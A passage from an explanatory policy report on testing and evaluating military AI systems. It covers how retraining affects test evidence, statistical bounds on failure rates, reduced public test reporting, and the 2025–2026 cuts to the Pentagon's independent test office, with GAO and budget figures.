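Retraining changes the model, so its passing test results apply to the old version. The new version may recognise launchers better in snow but confuse them with fire engines, a mistake the old version did not make. According to the Department of Defense's manual, even retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may affect its performance.

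Earlier evidence can become outdated even if nobody changes the software. If the enemy starts using a new type of launcher, the old test pictures no longer represent the valley. The manual requires a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or surroundings that may call for more tests. It also directs testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version if its performance becomes a problem. It does not set a single threshold for retesting, and new weights might not reopen the system's security approval.

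Starting again after every update would leave soldiers with old software, so testers need ways to carry some evidence forward.

*Differential testing*, which the manual lists among its methods, compares similar programs on the same inputs. Suppose testers run 10,000 recorded scenes through a munition's old and new classifiers, and the two disagree on 80. People can examine those 80 first, and if the old version was right in 50 of them, the update has made the munition worse in at least some conditions. The comparison is good for finding what an update broke, but it cannot show that either version is safe because it misses every mistake that both share.

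Test evidence about unchanged parts can remain valid. If engineers retrain the classifier but leave the enforcement gate alone, they don't have to repeat tests of whether the gate blocks attacks outside the marked area. But they need to test the connection between the two, because the new classifier may report its scores on a different scale and make a 95% threshold much easier to pass.

Statisticians can also count each old trial as a fraction w of a new one:

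effective number of trials = new trials + w × old trials

With 300 clean trials of the old version and 100 of the new, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% if w, the weight given to the old trials, is 0, 1.2% if w is 0.5, and 0.75% if w is 1. The method makes the assumption visible, but a programme in a hurry has a reason to choose a high w. Testers outside the programme should set w before they see the new results.

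The hidden test data also become less reliable with reuse. Developers learn something about the test from each pass or fail result, and after enough attempts they may pass by fitting its peculiarities. The manual's growing test set helps if testers add scenes faster than developers learn from the old ones.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes research for the operational test office on weapons "built to change over time". Some of this research concerns digital twins, simulations that are updated to match a particular real system. A twin could help testers try an update before anyone installs it, provided they keep checking the twin against the real weapon.

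### What the public can see

Few published tests of military AI report both the number of trials and the number of failures. The Guardrails flights, among the clearest examples, succeeded at all 14 test points, which would put the failure rate below about 19% if the trials were independent. Each success is stronger evidence than one in ordinary flight because the pilot was trying to break the limits. However, the flights show little about how the monitor would handle an AI pilot.

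Lockheed Martin's figure of 27 intercepts in eight flights by an AI agent is harder to use because it counts only successes. If no attempt failed and all 27 were independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10.5%. It would rise to 31% if attempts on the same flight were so alike that each flight counted as one trial.

Neither result comes from an operational test of a weapon about to enter service. The research for the test office included prototype methods for testing an optical sensor in real-world conditions, but a trial of test methods does not show how reliable a fielded weapon is.

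Public information has also become scarcer. The test office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major weapons. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. According to Senator Warren's office, they were gone by 31 July.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports. In their letter of 12 August, they argue that Congress always intended the public to have them. The sentence they quote from the law requires an unclassified version for Congress when a report is classified or controlled, but does not mention a website. Their case for publication is still strong, because the removed reports were already unclassified.

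Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who learned that the munition fails in a certain kind of smoke would make that smoke. The Pentagon could still publish the number of trials and failures, the software version, and whether an independent team played the enemy, while keeping the conditions of each failure secret.

### The cuts to the test office

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office in May 2025. He called some of its work "redundant, nonessential" and blamed the office for slowing weapons delivery (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). The next month, House appropriators asked him to justify the cuts, citing a growing need for independent tests, especially of cyber and electronic warfare (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*).

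The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table combines GAO's figures with those in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under the office's oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
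| Funding | $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 | $112.4 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

Senator Warren's letter puts the original number of civilian posts at 126, but GAO's table adds up to 89. On GAO's figures, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to almost six in June 2025, then to about four after it regained some posts. This ratio is crude because not every post involves overseeing weapons.

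GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. These accounts come from people whose own office was losing staff, but the loss of posts and data access supports what they said.

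The cuts may affect AI most in programmes that use the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. A drone with frequently updated software is a natural candidate for this route. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list, according to the letter's account of GAO's findings. Staff worried that the military services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

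The White House's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A House subcommittee draft in June provided $127.4 million, $15 million more than the request but still 62% below the previous year's funding (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The full committee approved its defence funding bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

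The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its bill in mid-November, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a figure. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to perform its legal duties. The request is a third of the previous level, so the secretary ought to show which duties the office can still perform, and for how many programmes.

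### Frameworks and standard methods

Section 1533 of the same act requires the Pentagon to set up a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework could help assess the generative AI that Manual 5000.101 excludes. It is not due until June 2027, so officials who approved systems in December 2026 could not rely on it.

NSPM-11 set an earlier deadline, 3 October, for standard methods of testing AI in national security. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The methods have to include ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and to maintain them afterwards. The White House's order provides for publication only "where appropriate", so the absence of a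 public document would not show that the officials missed the deadline.

Common test methods would let one office understand another's results without repeating every test. But if every office uses the same scenarios, developers can tune their models to those scenarios. A standard should specify how testers choose conditions, count failures and report software versions, and leave the scenarios to independent teams.

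The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* approves of the definitions in NSPM-11 but notes that a standard depends on the means to verify it, including independent evaluation, trained people and computing power. The memorandum also called for a plan by 3 September that should include a test range for national security AI. The range can be built only if Congress funds it.
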